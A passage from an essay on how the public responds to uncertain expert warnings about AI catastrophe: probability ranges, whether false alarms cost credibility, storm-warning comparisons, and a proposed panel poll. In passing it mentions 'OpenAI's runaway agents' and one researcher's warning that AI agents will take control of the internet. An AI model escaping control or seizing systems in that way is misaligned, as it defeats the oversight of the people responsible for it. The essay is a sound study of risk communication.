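These results favour "between 10% and 60%" over "nobody really knows", but they only partly apply to a warning about AI. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the estimate, and the widest range in the second experiment was only twice that. The top of Ruth's range is six times the bottom. People could also in principle count the unemployed, unlike future catastrophes, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they have to make decisions about the future. Listeners might therefore trust Ruth less for giving a range, or become more cautious about AI because of it, and experiments on present-day statistics don't show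 which.

### If the catastrophe doesn't come

One argument for silence is that a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. Whether Ruth should accept this argument depends on how much damage a false alarm would do, which the studies of AI audiences didn't measure. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people right after they read the headlines, and the Harvard audience answered the same evening, so nobody in either study had time to see a warning fail.

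Listeners' trust in an expert should depend on what she claimed. If 2037 arrives without a catastrophe, a careful listener should hardly hold it against an expert who gave a 10% chance of one by 2036. But if she had said 95% and a sceptic had said 1%, the outcome would favour the sceptic by about 20 to one.

Real listeners may be less careful. Jones holds Bill Gates's failed forecast about spam against people who had nothing to do with it, so a false alarm may also hurt the credibility of others who gave more modest warnings. But Hinton and others have been warning the public since 2023, and most Americans were still worried in 2026. This is only weak evidence that people haven't grown tired of the subject, because few of the warnings had a deadline that has passed, and OpenAI's runaway agents gave people a new reason to worry.

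Storm warnings could provide better evidence, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone can see afterwards whether the storm came. But the results may not apply to Ruth's warning. A family that drives inland for nothing suffers from the mistake and knows that it was one. Someone who hears Ruth on the radio loses nothing unless governments act, and because her 60% has no deadline, no particular year will prove her wrong. False alarms might therefore affect responses to storm warnings a lot and responses to hers only a little. Or resentment might arrive all at once if a government halted AI development on her advice and people came to think the halt had been unnecessary.

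A pollster could use Coxon's warning about AI agents taking control of the internet to measure how listeners respond. They could ask a few thousand people now how much they trust him and other researchers who warn about AI, then ask the same people again after his September 2027 deadline.
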